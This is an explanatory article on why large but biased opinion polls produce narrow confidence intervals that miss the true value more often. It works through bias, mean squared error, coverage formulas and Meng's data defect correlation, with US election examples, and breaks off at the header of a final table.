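# Why larger biased polls give narrower intervals that miss the truth more often

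## Polls, margins of error and what an interval promises

An opinion poll estimates what a large population thinks from the answers of a small part of it. A different sample would have given a slightly different result, so pollsters publish a margin of error with each estimate, such as the "plus or minus 3 points" in news reports. The estimate plus or minus its margin gives a confidence interval, a range computed from the sample by a method meant to capture the true value in a stated share of repeated polls, usually 95%. The margin measures only the error due to chance in who is sampled, and it shrinks as more people answer. If people who answer polls differ in their opinions from those who don't, the estimate is off by an amount that stays the same however many answer. Readers can therefore be misled when they reasonably take a bigger poll with a smaller margin for a better one.

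Suppose that half of all voters support a candidate, but her supporters are slightly more willing to talk to pollsters, so 52% of the people who would answer support her. One pollster interviews 1,000 people and another, recruiting in the same way, interviews 10,000. Both will typically get a result near 52%. The small poll's interval then runs from about 49% to 55%, which includes the true 50%, while the large poll's runs from about 51% to 53% and misses it. If both pollsters repeated their polls many times, the small poll's interval would contain the truth about three times in four and the large poll's about one time in fifty, although both are nominally 95% intervals. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng named this the big data paradox in 2018. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of a 2024 US presidential poll, quotes his summary: "The bigger the data,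 the surer we fool ourselves."

### Where "plus or minus 3 points" comes from

The margin of error calculation assumes a simple random sample, in which every group of n people is equally likely to be selected and everyone selected answers. A 1941 newspaper story about the Gallup poll, reprinted in Scientific American's *The Secret Sauce in Opinion Polling*, compared such a sample to a spoonful of soup. If the soup is well stirred, one spoonful is enough to judge the pot, whatever its size.

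Let p be the share of the population that supports the candidate, and score each respondent 1 for support and 0 otherwise. The average of the scores is the sample proportion, and this is the poll's estimate. A single score has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate:

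standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p near one half, the standard error is about 0.5/√n. With 1,000 respondents, that is 0.5/31.6 = 0.0158, or 1.6 percentage points. Gelman (2021), in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*, gives a coin-tossing example in which 1,000 flips might come up heads 490 or 515 times, and only rarely exactly 500.

Over many samples, the estimates follow a nearly normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on p, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The margin of sampling error is the half-width of the 95% interval, here 1.96 × 1.58 = 3.1 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many respondents, and 10,000 respondents reduce it to 1.0 point. This margin applies to one candidate's share. In a two-way race, a point more for one candidate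 is a point less for the other, so the margin on the lead is twice as wide, about 6 points for a poll of 1,000.

Published margins are usually somewhat larger than this formula gives because pollsters count people from underrepresented groups more heavily, and uneven weights make an estimate noisier. The design effect is the factor by which the variance grows. Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.82 for a survey of 1,448 registered voters in New York State that October. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.6 points, and multiplying by the square root of 1.82 gives the 3.5 points that Marist published. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) likewise reports a margin of 1.4 points for a survey of 9,750 respondents, for which the simple formula gives 1.0. The design effect accounts only for chance error, so a poll can have a correct design effect and still be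 centred on the wrong value.

### What the 95% describes

Each new sample gives a new interval, while the true value stays the same. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value, and the stated share, 95%, is the nominal coverage. Coverage is therefore a property of the method for computing intervals, not of the one interval in the newspaper. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes a confidence procedure, which is random, from a confidence interval, which is observed and fixed. Once a pollster has computed an interval of 49% to 55%, the truth is either in that range or not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that the 95% holds across many studies only if all the assumptions behind the intervals are correct, which is the condition that matters most for polling.

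People easily lose this distinction. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a 2026 systematic review, found that even a 1999 study on the subject presented as correct the statement that an interval shows where the true mean "is likely to reside". *Polling Accuracy*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, explains the margin of error in nearly the same words, saying that if a poll finds 50% support with a margin of 3 points, true support is "likely" between 47% and 53%. This shorthand does little harm when the rule actually has 95% coverage. In the example above, the large poll's rule has 2% coverage, so a reader who treats its interval as the likely range of the truth will almost always be wrong.

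The 95% also does not describe how often polls agree with one another. If two unbiased polls have the same standard error, the chance that the first poll's 95% interval contains the second poll's estimate is 83%, according to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The chance is also 83% if both polls have the same bias, because the bias cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Two polls that recruit people in the same way can therefore agree as often as unbiased polls do while both miss the truth.

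### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when pollsters repeat the poll in the same way. It is the average estimate over all repetitions minus the true value. In the example, it is 52 − 50 = 2 points. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average, and it equals the standard error squared. Statisticians measure a poll's whole error with the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance of the estimate from the truth.

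The three quantities fit together simply. The error of one poll is the distance from the estimate to its average, plus the distance from that average to the truth. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term. The first distance averages zero over repetitions and the second is a constant, so the cross term vanishes on average, and what remains is

mean squared error = variance + bias²

For the two polls of the example, in percentage points (squared points for the variance and the mean squared error):

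| | 1,000 respondents | 10,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Margin of sampling error | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Bias | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 6.5 | 4.25 |
| Square root of the mean squared error | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Interviewing ten times as many people cuts a poll's published margin of error by two thirds but its typical total error by only about a fifth. The larger poll is still more accurate, but its margin overstates its accuracy by far more than the smaller poll's does.

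Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, prove that when a pollster knows nothing about the preferences of people who did not answer, the largest possible variance falls in proportion to 1/n, while the largest possible bias does not change with n. They note that survey statisticians have long recommended measuring accuracy by mean squared error, but pollsters still publish margins based only on variance. They propose a "total margin of error" to replace these margins. Pollsters rely on variance partly because they can compute it from the sample, whereas computing the bias requires the true value, which the poll was meant to estimate.

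### How bias enters a poll

Some people have no chance of being selected for a poll. Pew recruits its panel from a Postal Service address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. The *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) of AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, says its sample excludes people whose only address is a P.O. box and people in some newly built homes. Survey researchers call this exclusion noncoverage, a term unrelated to the coverage of an interval.

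Many more people could take part and do not. Nonresponse bias arises when those who answer differ from those who do not on the thing the poll measures. Its size follows from the identity with which Dominitz and Manski begin, that the population's support is an average of the two groups' support, each weighted by its share:

bias = share who do not answer × (support among those who answer − support among those who do not)

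If the two groups think alike, the bracket is zero and even a response rate of 1% causes no bias. If they differ, the share of the difference that enters the estimate equals one minus the response rate. That share is 64% when 36% of people respond and 99% when 1% do.

Response rates to American telephone polls have fallen sharply since 1997. Pew's phone surveys had a response rate of 36% that year and 9% in 2016, and Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) put the figure at 6% for 2018. For a set of battleground-state polls in spring 2024, the New York Times and Siena College called about 410,000 voters and spoke with 4,097, or 1%. Pew has since moved most of its work to a standing online panel, where 87% of the members invited between May 26 and June 1, 2026 completed the survey. That rate leaves out the people lost at earlier stages.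 Only 12% of people had answered the original recruitment survey, 74% of those had agreed to join the panel, and 40% of the joiners were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. AP-NORC's comparable figure for July 2026 is 7.4%.

A low response rate biases a poll only if the decision to answer is related to the opinion being measured. Pew Research Center found little relationship between response rates and accuracy in studies from 1997 to 2016, and nonpartisan polls of the 2018 midterm elections were more accurate than the average for midterms since 1998. But the decision to answer is clearly related to some subjects, such as volunteering, and polls about volunteering come out biased even after standard weighting. Graduates also answer polls more often. Mike Noble, an Arizona pollster, told Straight Arrow's *Inside America's political polling problem*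 (2026) that college-educated and white-collar people take surveys "like it's a hobby".

Respondents' answers can also introduce error. Deliberate concealment seems to play a small part. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) describes a committee that tested the "shy Trump" theory in five ways and found little or no support for it. Faulty reports of past votes may matter more. Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting found in *Total Recall Bias* that a disproportionate number of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 no longer say they did. Many pollsters weight their samples until the recalled vote matches the official result. If some Trump voters deny their vote, this method gives extra weight to those who admit it, and the weighted sample ends up with too many Trump voters. They estimate the resulting error at 1 to 2 points in a typical poll of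 voting intentions for Congress.

Pre-election polls carry another risk because the population they aim to measure does not yet exist. About a third of eligible Americans do not vote in presidential elections, and pollsters have to guess which of their respondents will. In the last three weeks of the 2026 midterm campaign, polls of the national House vote had Democrats ahead by about 9 points; by mid-November the party was on course to win it by about 14. The polling analyst G. Elliott Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the miss to pollsters' models for identifying likely voters. In his own polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result, and their 2024 votes matched those of the actual electorate. He concedes that a match on past votes cannot rule out every kind of nonresponse.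 His data on the actual electorate also come from a survey, so the comparison would miss people who avoid both surveys.

### The assumption of zero bias

The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) includes none of these errors, only a proportion and the sample size. An interval based on it has 95% coverage only if the bias is zero. Gelman ranks sampling error as the least important way for a poll to go wrong. He estimates that in public polls the other errors are on average about as large as sampling error, and adds that more and larger surveys do not reduce them. AAPOR and Pew Research Center give a rule of thumb that the real potential for error is about twice the published margin. That is more than Gelman's estimate implies, since independent errors of equal size combine to about 1.4 times either one.

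In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin of error, compared with an expected 5%. Some of that excess is still chance, because his theoretical margin leaves out the design effect. If Marist's design effect of 1.82 were typical, the noise from weighting would by itself raise the share of misses to about 15%. Other errors that the formula omits must account for the rest.

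## How a fixed bias lowers coverage as the sample grows

A biased poll's 95% interval contains the true value less than 95% of the time. How much less depends on the bias divided by the standard error, which survey statisticians call the bias ratio (Särndal, Swensson and Wretman, *Model Assisted Survey Sampling*, 1992). A bias of 2 points lowers coverage slightly when the standard error is 5 points, but to almost zero when it is half a point. As more people answer, the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same, so the ratio rises and coverage falls.

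### The coverage formula

Let r be the bias ratio, and measure every error in standard errors. The error of a single poll is then r, its bias, plus a chance error Z that changes with each new sample. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it contains the true value when Z + r lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Subtracting r gives the condition on the chance error alone:

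−1.96 − r ≤ Z ≤ 1.96 − r

For samples of the usual size, Z follows very nearly the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Statisticians write Φ(x) for the probability that such a variable is at most x. The probability that Z falls between the two limits is therefore

coverage = Φ(1.96 − r) − Φ(−1.96 − r)

Suppose the poll overstates a candidate's support, so that r is positive. The first term is the probability that the interval does not lie entirely above the truth. This includes cases where the interval lies entirely below the truth, so the second term subtracts their probability. With no bias, the two terms are 0.975 and 0.025, so coverage is 95%. With a bias of one standard error, they are 0.832 and 0.002, so coverage is 83%. *Bias and Coverage*, a chapter of course notes with the same derivation, also gives coverage of 92% for a bias ratio of one half,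 48% for 2 and 15% for 3.

The sign of the bias doesn't affect coverage, but it determines whether the intervals miss mostly above or mostly below the truth. In the poll of 1,000 with a 2-point upward bias, the bias ratio is 1.26. About 24% of the intervals lie entirely above the truth, and fewer than one in a thousand lie entirely below it. Intervals from an unbiased poll would miss equally often on each side.

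A bias that is small relative to the standard error barely lowers coverage, because it adds only slightly more misses on one side than it removes on the other. If an upward bias is a tenth of the standard error, the share of intervals that lie too high rises from 2.5% to 3.1%, and the share that lie too low falls from 2.5% to 2.0%. The overall miss rate goes from 5.0% to 5.1%. In his textbook *Sampling Techniques*, first published in 1953, the statistician William Cochran tabulated the probability of an error larger than 1.96 standard errors, which is one minus the coverage, for a range of ratios of bias to standard error.

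When r, the ratio of the bias to the standard error, is below about 1, coverage is close to 95% minus 11.5 points times r². Since r² is proportional to the number of respondents, each added interview at first lowers coverage by about the same amount.

The formula treats the standard error as known, although pollsters estimate it from the sample. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) proves, for a different kind of estimate, that this makes no difference in large samples. The proof also shows that coverage falls steadily as the bias ratio rises, and that it tends to zero if the bias stays fixed while the sample grows. If the bias instead shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the ratio stays constant and coverage settles at some level below 95%. Morris, White and Crowther (2017) give the same condition in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, writing that low coverage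 due to bias gets worse with sample size unless the bias shrinks at least that fast. Some statistical methods have a bias that shrinks this way, for instance because an approximation improves with more data. A poll's bias does not shrink when the pollster calls more people from the same list, asks the same questions, and finds people no more willing to answer.

### A 2-point bias at five sample sizes

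The table below applies the formula to the earlier example, in which a candidate has 50% support and her polls centre on 52%. The last column gives the share of polls whose estimate is within 3 points of the truth.

| Respondents | Standard error (points) | Bias ratio | Coverage | Root mean squared error (points) | Within 3 points of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 93% | 5.4 | 42% |
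| 400 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 87% | 3.2 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 76% | 2.5 | 74% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 48% | 2.2 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2% | 2.1 | 98% |

As the sample grows, the intervals miss the truth more often, even though the estimates get closer to it. A poll of 10,000 people almost always comes within 3 points of the truth, while fewer than half of polls of 100 do. But the larger poll's 1-point margin of error greatly overstates its accuracy.

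A larger sample reduces the typical size of a biased poll's error, but if the bias is large enough to reverse the order of the candidates, it also makes the poll more likely to show the wrong one ahead. Suppose the candidate's true support is 49%, so she is narrowly losing, and the polls centre on 51%. A poll of 100 shows her ahead 58% of the time, a poll of 1,000 74% of the time, and a poll of 10,000 98% of the time. Without the bias, the poll of 10,000 would show her ahead only 2% of the time. Small polls show the right leader more often only because their chance errors sometimes offset the bias.

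Almost all surveys have some nonresponse bias, but Meng (2018) remarks in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* that a small sample gives some protection against being completely misled. Its large standard error keeps the bias ratio (bias divided by standard error) low. Meng plots coverage against this ratio, using intervals of 2 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96 for simplicity. Coverage is 50% at a ratio of 2 and essentially zero at a ratio of 5. With a 2-point bias, a poll reaches a ratio of 2 at 2,500 respondents and a ratio of 5 at about 15,600. Most published polls have fewer than 2,500 respondents.

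Small samples keep coverage higher because their intervals are wider, and other sources of noise that widen the interval have the same effect. If uneven weights raised the variance of the poll of 1,000 by a factor of 1.82, the design effect Marist published for its New York survey, and left the bias unchanged, the standard error would rise from 1.6 to 2.1 points and coverage from 76% to 84%. The root mean squared error would also rise, from 2.5 to 2.9 points, so the poll would be less accurate despite its higher coverage.

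An interval centred on a biased estimate can still have about its stated coverage if its width reflects the total error, including bias. *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators* (2025) compares an unbiased estimator with a biased one that has the same mean squared error, and gives both intervals the same width. At the 90% level, coverage of the interval around the biased estimator never falls below 89.995%, and it exceeds 90% for most combinations of bias and variance. In the polling example, the same approach means replacing the standard error with the root mean squared error. For 10,000 respondents, the half-width of the 95% interval would then be 4.0 points instead of 1.0, and coverage would be nearly 100%. For 100 respondents, the half-width would be 10.6 points instead of 9.8, and coverage would be 95%.

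This works only at high confidence levels. According to the paper, 68% intervals around a biased estimator can fall far short of their stated coverage. When almost all of the error is bias, every estimate lies about one root mean squared error from the truth, so an interval that extends about that far either side of the estimate may just miss the truth each time. In the poll of 10,000, a 68% interval built this way would have 54% coverage. Such intervals are also hard to use in practice at any confidence level, because the root mean squared error includes the bias, which pollsters don't know.

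### The accuracy ceiling

The root mean squared error in the table falls quickly at first and then hardly at all. It can never go below 2 points, the size of the bias. An unbiased simple random sample has a standard error of 2 points when 50/√n = 2, so n = 625. A poll with a 2-point bias, however large, is therefore never more accurate than an unbiased simple random sample of 625 people.

The effective sample size shows how far each poll gets toward this ceiling. It is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. In squared percentage points, a simple random sample of m people has a mean squared error of 2,500/m, and a poll of n people with a 2-point bias has one of 2,500/n + 4. Setting the two equal and dividing by 2,500 gives

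1/m = 1/n + 1/625

A poll of 100 people has an effective size of 86, so the bias hardly matters. The effective size is 385 for a poll of 1,000 and 588 for a poll of 10,000. The first 625 interviews bring the effective size to about 312, and the next 9,375 add only about 276.

At 625 respondents the variance equals the squared bias, and in larger polls the squared bias makes up most of the mean squared error. Its share is 14% in the poll of 100, 62% in the poll of 1,000 and 94% in the poll of 10,000. In *Dealing with Survey Nonresponse in Data Collection, in Estimation*, a lecture on large government surveys of people and households, the statistician Carl-Erik Särndal notes that squared bias is typically the dominant part of the mean squared error. He adds that some bias always remains after adjustment, however good the information used.

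Meng derives the factor by which the usual interval is too narrow. It is the square root of the ratio of the actual to the effective sample size. For the 2-point bias, this factor is 1.6 at 1,000 respondents and 4.1 at 10,000.

For a candidate near 50%, the ceiling is (50/b)², where b is the bias in points, so doubling the bias cuts the ceiling to a quarter. The table gives the ceiling for four biases, along with the sample sizes at which coverage falls to 90% and to 50%.

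| Bias (points) | Accuracy ceiling (size of simple random sample) | Coverage falls to 90% at | Coverage falls to 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 4,300 | 38,400 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 1,100 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 625 | 270 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 278 | 120 | 1,070 |

Halving the bias quadruples every number in the row. A poll of 1,000 with a 1-point bias has a root mean squared error of 1.9 points, so it is more accurate than any poll with a 2-point bias, however large. A pollster with a fixed budget may therefore do better to spend it on reaching reluctant respondents than on adding willing ones.

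The second column also shows that a half-point bias lowers coverage by only about 1 point at a sample size of 1,000, so even a long series of such polls would give little sign of it. In a survey of 40,000 people, the same bias would make the interval miss the truth about half the time.

### When the bias varies from poll to poll

So far every poll has had the same bias. But bias can vary between polls, because pollsters recruit in different ways and groups that are reluctant to answer in one election may be keen to answer in the next. Suppose each poll has its own bias, which would stay the same if the pollster repeated that poll, and these biases are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. Some polls then favour the candidate and others her opponent, and the polls are right on average.

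Across all these polls, the bias acts as a second source of random error. The total error is normal with mean zero, and its variance is the squared standard error plus 4. If r now stands for the standard deviation of the bias divided by the standard error, the total error has a standard deviation of √(1 + r²) standard errors, and the usual interval still allows for only one. Its coverage is

coverage = 2Φ(1.96 / √(1 + r²)) − 1

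| Respondents | Coverage with a fixed 2-point bias | Coverage with a varying bias (standard deviation 2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 93% |
| 400 | 87% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 78% |
| 2,500 | 48% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 12% |

The average squared bias is 4 in both cases, so the root mean squared error at each sample size and the accuracy ceiling are the same. Coverage is almost the same up to 1,000 respondents, because in small polls the loss of coverage is proportional to the squared bias and so depends only on its average.

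With a fixed bias, every poll is off by 2 points, so nearly every interval misses once the margin is well below 2 points. With a varying bias, some polls have a bias close to zero, and their intervals still usually contain the true value. Other polls have a bias of 4 points or more, but this hardly lowers average coverage, because intervals with a 2-point bias already miss nearly every time. At 10,000 respondents the margin is about 1 point, and about 38% of the polls with a varying bias are biased by less than that, which is close to the 37% coverage in the table. As the sample grows, coverage with a varying bias falls toward zero roughly in proportion to the margin, so it takes about four times as many respondents to halve it.

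Few individual polls have coverage near the 37% average. At 10,000 respondents, a poll with a half-point bias has 83% coverage and a poll with a 3-point bias has practically none. *National Versus Domain* (2026) reports the same pattern in employment rates estimated for many parts of a population. The statistical model used there pulls each estimate toward the national average, which biases the estimates for groups far from that average. In simulated repetitions, the intervals for those groups missed the truth every time, while intervals for groups near the average contained it about 99% of the time. An average figure such as 93% hides this difference. Coverage was more closely related to a group's distance from the national average (rank correlation −0.49) than to its size (−0.19). The paper concludes that the intervals were wide enough and failed because they were centred on the wrong value.

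Which column applies to a real poll depends on whether the repetitions are polls of one election or of many. Many polls of the same election may err in the same direction, which is closer to the fixed case. The direction of the error changes over many elections, which is closer to the varying case.

The 10,443 American polls that G. Elliott Morris compared with election results span 27 years, so a varying bias describes them better than a fixed one. If the polls had about 1,000 respondents each and no other source of error, a bias that varied with a standard deviation of 2 points would make 22% of their intervals miss the result, close to the 23% he found. If weighting added as much noise as in Marist's survey, a standard deviation of about 1.5 points would be enough to produce that rate.

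## What the bias depends on: sample quality, sample size and population size

A poll's bias comes from how people end up in the sample. In 2018 Meng published an exact formula that splits the error of any sample average into three factors: how closely being in the sample is correlated with the opinion, a term that depends on the share of the population in the sample, and how much opinions vary. Unlike the usual margin of error, the formula includes population size, and some writers have concluded that polls of large countries are bound to be worse than polls of small ones. Whether that follows depends on what stays the same as the sample or the population grows.

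### An exact formula for the error

In a population of N people, let X be 1 for each person who supports the candidate and 0 for everyone else. Let R be 1 for each person whose answer the poll records and 0 for everyone else. If n people are in the sample, the population average of R is f = n/N, the sampled fraction. The population average of X is p, the candidate's true support.

The poll's estimate is the number of supporters in the sample divided by the sample size. A person adds to the numerator only if both labels are 1, so the numerator is the sum of R × X over the population and the denominator is the sum of R. Dividing both by N turns the sums into averages, and subtracting p gives the error:

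error = (average of RX) / f − p = (average of RX − f × p) / f

The bracket on the right is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance of R and X. A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Write ρ for the correlation and σ for the standard deviation of X. Since R is 1 for a fraction f of people and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f then leaves

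error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person is in the sample and that person's answer.

For example, suppose five people in a population of ten support the candidate, and a poll reaches four people, three of them supporters. The estimate is 75%, which is 25 points too high. The average of RX is 0.3 and f × p is 0.2, so the covariance of R and X is 0.1, and dividing it by f = 0.4 gives the error of 0.25. The three factors are a correlation of 0.41, √(0.6/0.4) = 1.22 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and their product is also 0.25.

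The formula holds even if chance plays no part in who responds, with the same people answering every time and everyone else always refusing. Meng (2022), in *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, traces the covariance form to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross on the bias of ratios.

σ matters least of the three factors in election polling. It is 0.5 when support is 50% and still 0.4985 at 46.1%, Donald Trump's share of the popular vote in 2016. The middle factor is zero when the sample includes everyone and grows as the sampled fraction shrinks. It is about 10 when the sample is 1% of the population, and 481 for a poll of 1,000 among the 231,557,000 Americans eligible to vote in 2016. A poll of that size has a small error only if ρ is tiny.

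The correlation is easier to picture as a gap in participation. Let Δ be the share of supporters who are in the sample minus the share of everyone else who is. For a yes-or-no question the formula becomes

error = Δ × p(1 − p) / f

Suppose the race is tied, and the sample includes 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of other voters. Then f is 1%, and the poll puts Trump at 47.5%, an error of 2.5 points. The correlation ρ is −0.005. With a tied race and 1% of people in the sample, the size of ρ can't exceed about 0.1, even if every respondent is on the same side, because almost everyone has the same value of R. So a correlation that most researchers would dismiss as zero is a twentieth of the largest possible value, and the 2.5-point error is also a twentieth of the largest possible error.

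### What the correlation leaves out

A pollster cannot compute ρ from the poll, because everyone in the sample has R = 1 and a constant cannot be correlated with X. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about any self-selected sample, and adds that estimating ρ requires outside information or modelling assumptions. Meng argues that this must be so, because anyone who knew ρ could use the formula to calculate the poll's error, which cannot be known from the sample alone. After an election the error is known, and researchers can solve the formula for ρ.

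That calculation can mislead when respondents give wrong answers, because Meng's formula requires the recorded answers to be true. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, nevertheless describe ρ as a measure of total bias from any source. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that ρ is hard to interpret when people misreport. For example, suppose a sample of 1% of a tied electorate represents it exactly, but one in twenty of a candidate's supporters denies supporting her. The poll puts her at 47.5%, and solving for ρ gives −0.005, the same value as in the example above. A pollster who trusted that number would try to recruit more of her supporters, even though the sample already had the right share of them.

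Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that the formula applies only to estimating a population average. A poll that is always 2 points too high measures the change from one month to the next without bias, and a large sample makes that estimate more precise. Reinhart and Tibshirani ran one of the surveys that Bradley and colleagues criticised, so they had a stake in the argument, but Meng had already written in 2018 that data quality always depends on the purpose of the analysis.

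### Why population size cancels in a random sample

In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average but rarely exactly zero in any one sample. Its typical size follows from two expressions for the same mean squared error. Sampling theory gives (1 − f)/n × σ² × N/(N − 1), where the last factor is a small correction for a finite population. Meng's formula gives the average of ρ² times (1 − f)/f × σ². Since n = f × N, setting the two equal cancels everything except N:

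average of ρ² = 1/(N − 1)

The correlation in a simple random sample is typically about 1/√N, whatever the sample size. It is about 0.01 in a population of 10,000 and 0.000066 among the 231.6 million eligible voters of 2016.

This explains why the accuracy of a random sample depends on n and not on the population size, just as a spoonful is enough to judge a pot of soup of any size. For a given number of respondents, a larger population makes the sampled fraction smaller and the middle factor larger, roughly in proportion to √N. Random selection reduces the correlation ρ in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, ρ need not be as small as 1/√N. Meng remarks that it would take "a miracle" for it to be that small in a population as large as the American electorate without random sampling or something equivalent. For example, each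 person could toss a coin to decide whether to answer, and even a biased coin would work as long as its bias was unrelated to the person's opinion.

Dividing a poll's error by the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size gives a simple result:

error in standard errors = √(N − 1) × ρ

The sampled fraction and σ appear in both the error and the standard error of a simple random sample, so they cancel when the error is divided by the standard error. Meng's law of large populations follows: among studies with the same average ρ, this ratio grows in proportion to √N. With a ρ of 0.005, the error is half a standard error in a population of 10,000, 5 standard errors in a population of a million and 76 in the American electorate.

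This quantity is nearly the same as the bias ratio, which determines coverage, except that ρ in any one poll includes some chance error, while the bias ratio uses the average ρ. So in a poll whose standard error matches that of a simple random sample, the average ρ times √N determines how often the usual interval contains the truth.

### What 2.3 million answers are worth

The formula also gives a poll's effective sample size. Setting σ²/m, the approximate mean squared error of a simple random sample of m people, equal to ρ² × (1 − f)/f × σ² and solving for m gives the version that appears in *Six Statistical Senses* (2022):

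effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Meng applied the effective sample size formula to the 2016 presidential election. As many as 50 polls came out on a single day late in the campaign, and he roughly guessed that all the late polls together held answers from up to 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. From a large national election survey, he estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Trump. Then f/(1 − f) is 1/99 and 1/ρ² is 40,000, so the effective sample size is 404, which Meng rounds to 400. The 2.3 million answers are therefore as accurate as 400 answers from a simple random sample, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size.

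An analyst who ignored this would compute a margin of sampling error of 0.06 points. The actual error is 2.5 points, so the interval is centred about 75 standard errors from the truth. Even if ρ were only 0.001, the effective sample size would be 10,100 and the estimate would still be 15 standard errors off. Meng wrote in Scientific American that no competent campaign manager would stop campaigning because a poll of 400 people showed a win, but that some did stop in 2016, when the forecast seemed to rest on the equivalent of 2,300 polls of 1,000 people each.

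The 404 is the accuracy ceiling for a 2.5-point bias, calculated in a different way. As Meng uses it here, the formula includes only the average of ρ and omits its chance variation, which adds about 1/N to the average of ρ². With 1/N included, the reciprocal of the effective sample size is again 1/n + 1/ceiling. At 2.3 million respondents, the extra term makes almost no difference.

Pollsters traditionally calculate "effective sample size" with a much milder correction, due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. They divide the sample size by the design effect, which counts only the noise that weighting adds. By this measure, Marist's 1,448 interviews in New York, with a design effect of 1.82, have an effective sample size of about 796. Meng extends the design effect to the whole mean squared error, including bias, which makes it equal to (N − 1) times the average of ρ². For the pooled 2016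 polls, this extended design effect is about 5,800.

Because ρ is squared in the formula, small improvements in sample quality have a large effect. Cutting the correlation by 20% raises the effective sample size by 56%.

### More interviews or a larger population

The law of large populations assumes a fixed ρ, and the pooled-polls example applies the ρ from one survey to a far larger collection of answers. In practice ρ changes with sample size, so the effect of size on coverage depends on what else a pollster holds constant.

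If a pollster interviews more people but recruits them in the same way from the same population, the bias stays the same. By Meng's formula, the correlation ρ must then rise almost exactly in proportion to the square root of n. Coverage falls as it did in the polls with a fixed 2-point bias.

If ρ stayed constant instead, the bias would shrink at the same rate as the standard error. The bias would equal √(N − 1) × ρ standard errors at every sample size, so coverage would not change. The table compares the two cases for polls of a population of 7 million with a 2-point bias at 1,000 respondents.

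| Respondents | Same recruitment: correlation | Same recruitment: bias (points) | Same recruitment: coverage | Constant correlation: bias (points) | Constant correlation: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 2.0 | 76% | 2.0 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.0015 | 2.0 | 2% | 0.6 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 0.0048 | 2.0 | 0% | 0.2 | 76% |

A population of 7 million is about the size of Pennsylvania's electorate, which cast 7,034,206 votes in the 2024 presidential election. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* reports an average correlation of −0.0030 for Trump's share across the states, after an adjustment for turnout. With a correlation of that size, the formula gives a Pennsylvania poll of 1,000 a bias of 0.003 × 83.9 × 0.5, or 12.6 points. The bias falls to 4.0 points in a poll of 10,000 and 1.2 points in a poll of 100,000. In all three polls, the bias is about 8 standard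 errors.

If a pollster expanded the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 with the same recruitment, the bias would stay at 12.6 points and the correlation would rise to 0.0095. For the combined sample to have a bias of 4.0 points, the additional 9,000 respondents would need a bias of only 3.0 points, so the pollster would have to find a much better way of recruiting after the first 1,000 interviews. A poll of Pennsylvania with fewer than 64 respondents could not have a correlation of 0.003, because even a sample made up entirely of one candidate's supporters would have a lower correlation.

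A correlation (ρ) measured in one survey therefore doesn't carry over to a survey of a very different size. Meng's 2.3 million answers are best treated as a pool of polls with a 2.5-point bias. A bias of that size is ordinary for a set of election polls, so the example doesn't depend on where the value of ρ came from.

Population size matters when both ρ and the sampled fraction f stay constant. This happens if each person's chance of being in the sample depends only on that person's opinion. Suppose a race is tied in every state, and 4.2 of every 10,000 supporters of one candidate answer a survey, compared with 3.8 of every 10,000 other voters. Then f is 0.0004 and ρ is 0.001 in every state, and larger states supply more respondents.

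| Voters in the state | Respondents | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Bias ratio | Coverage |
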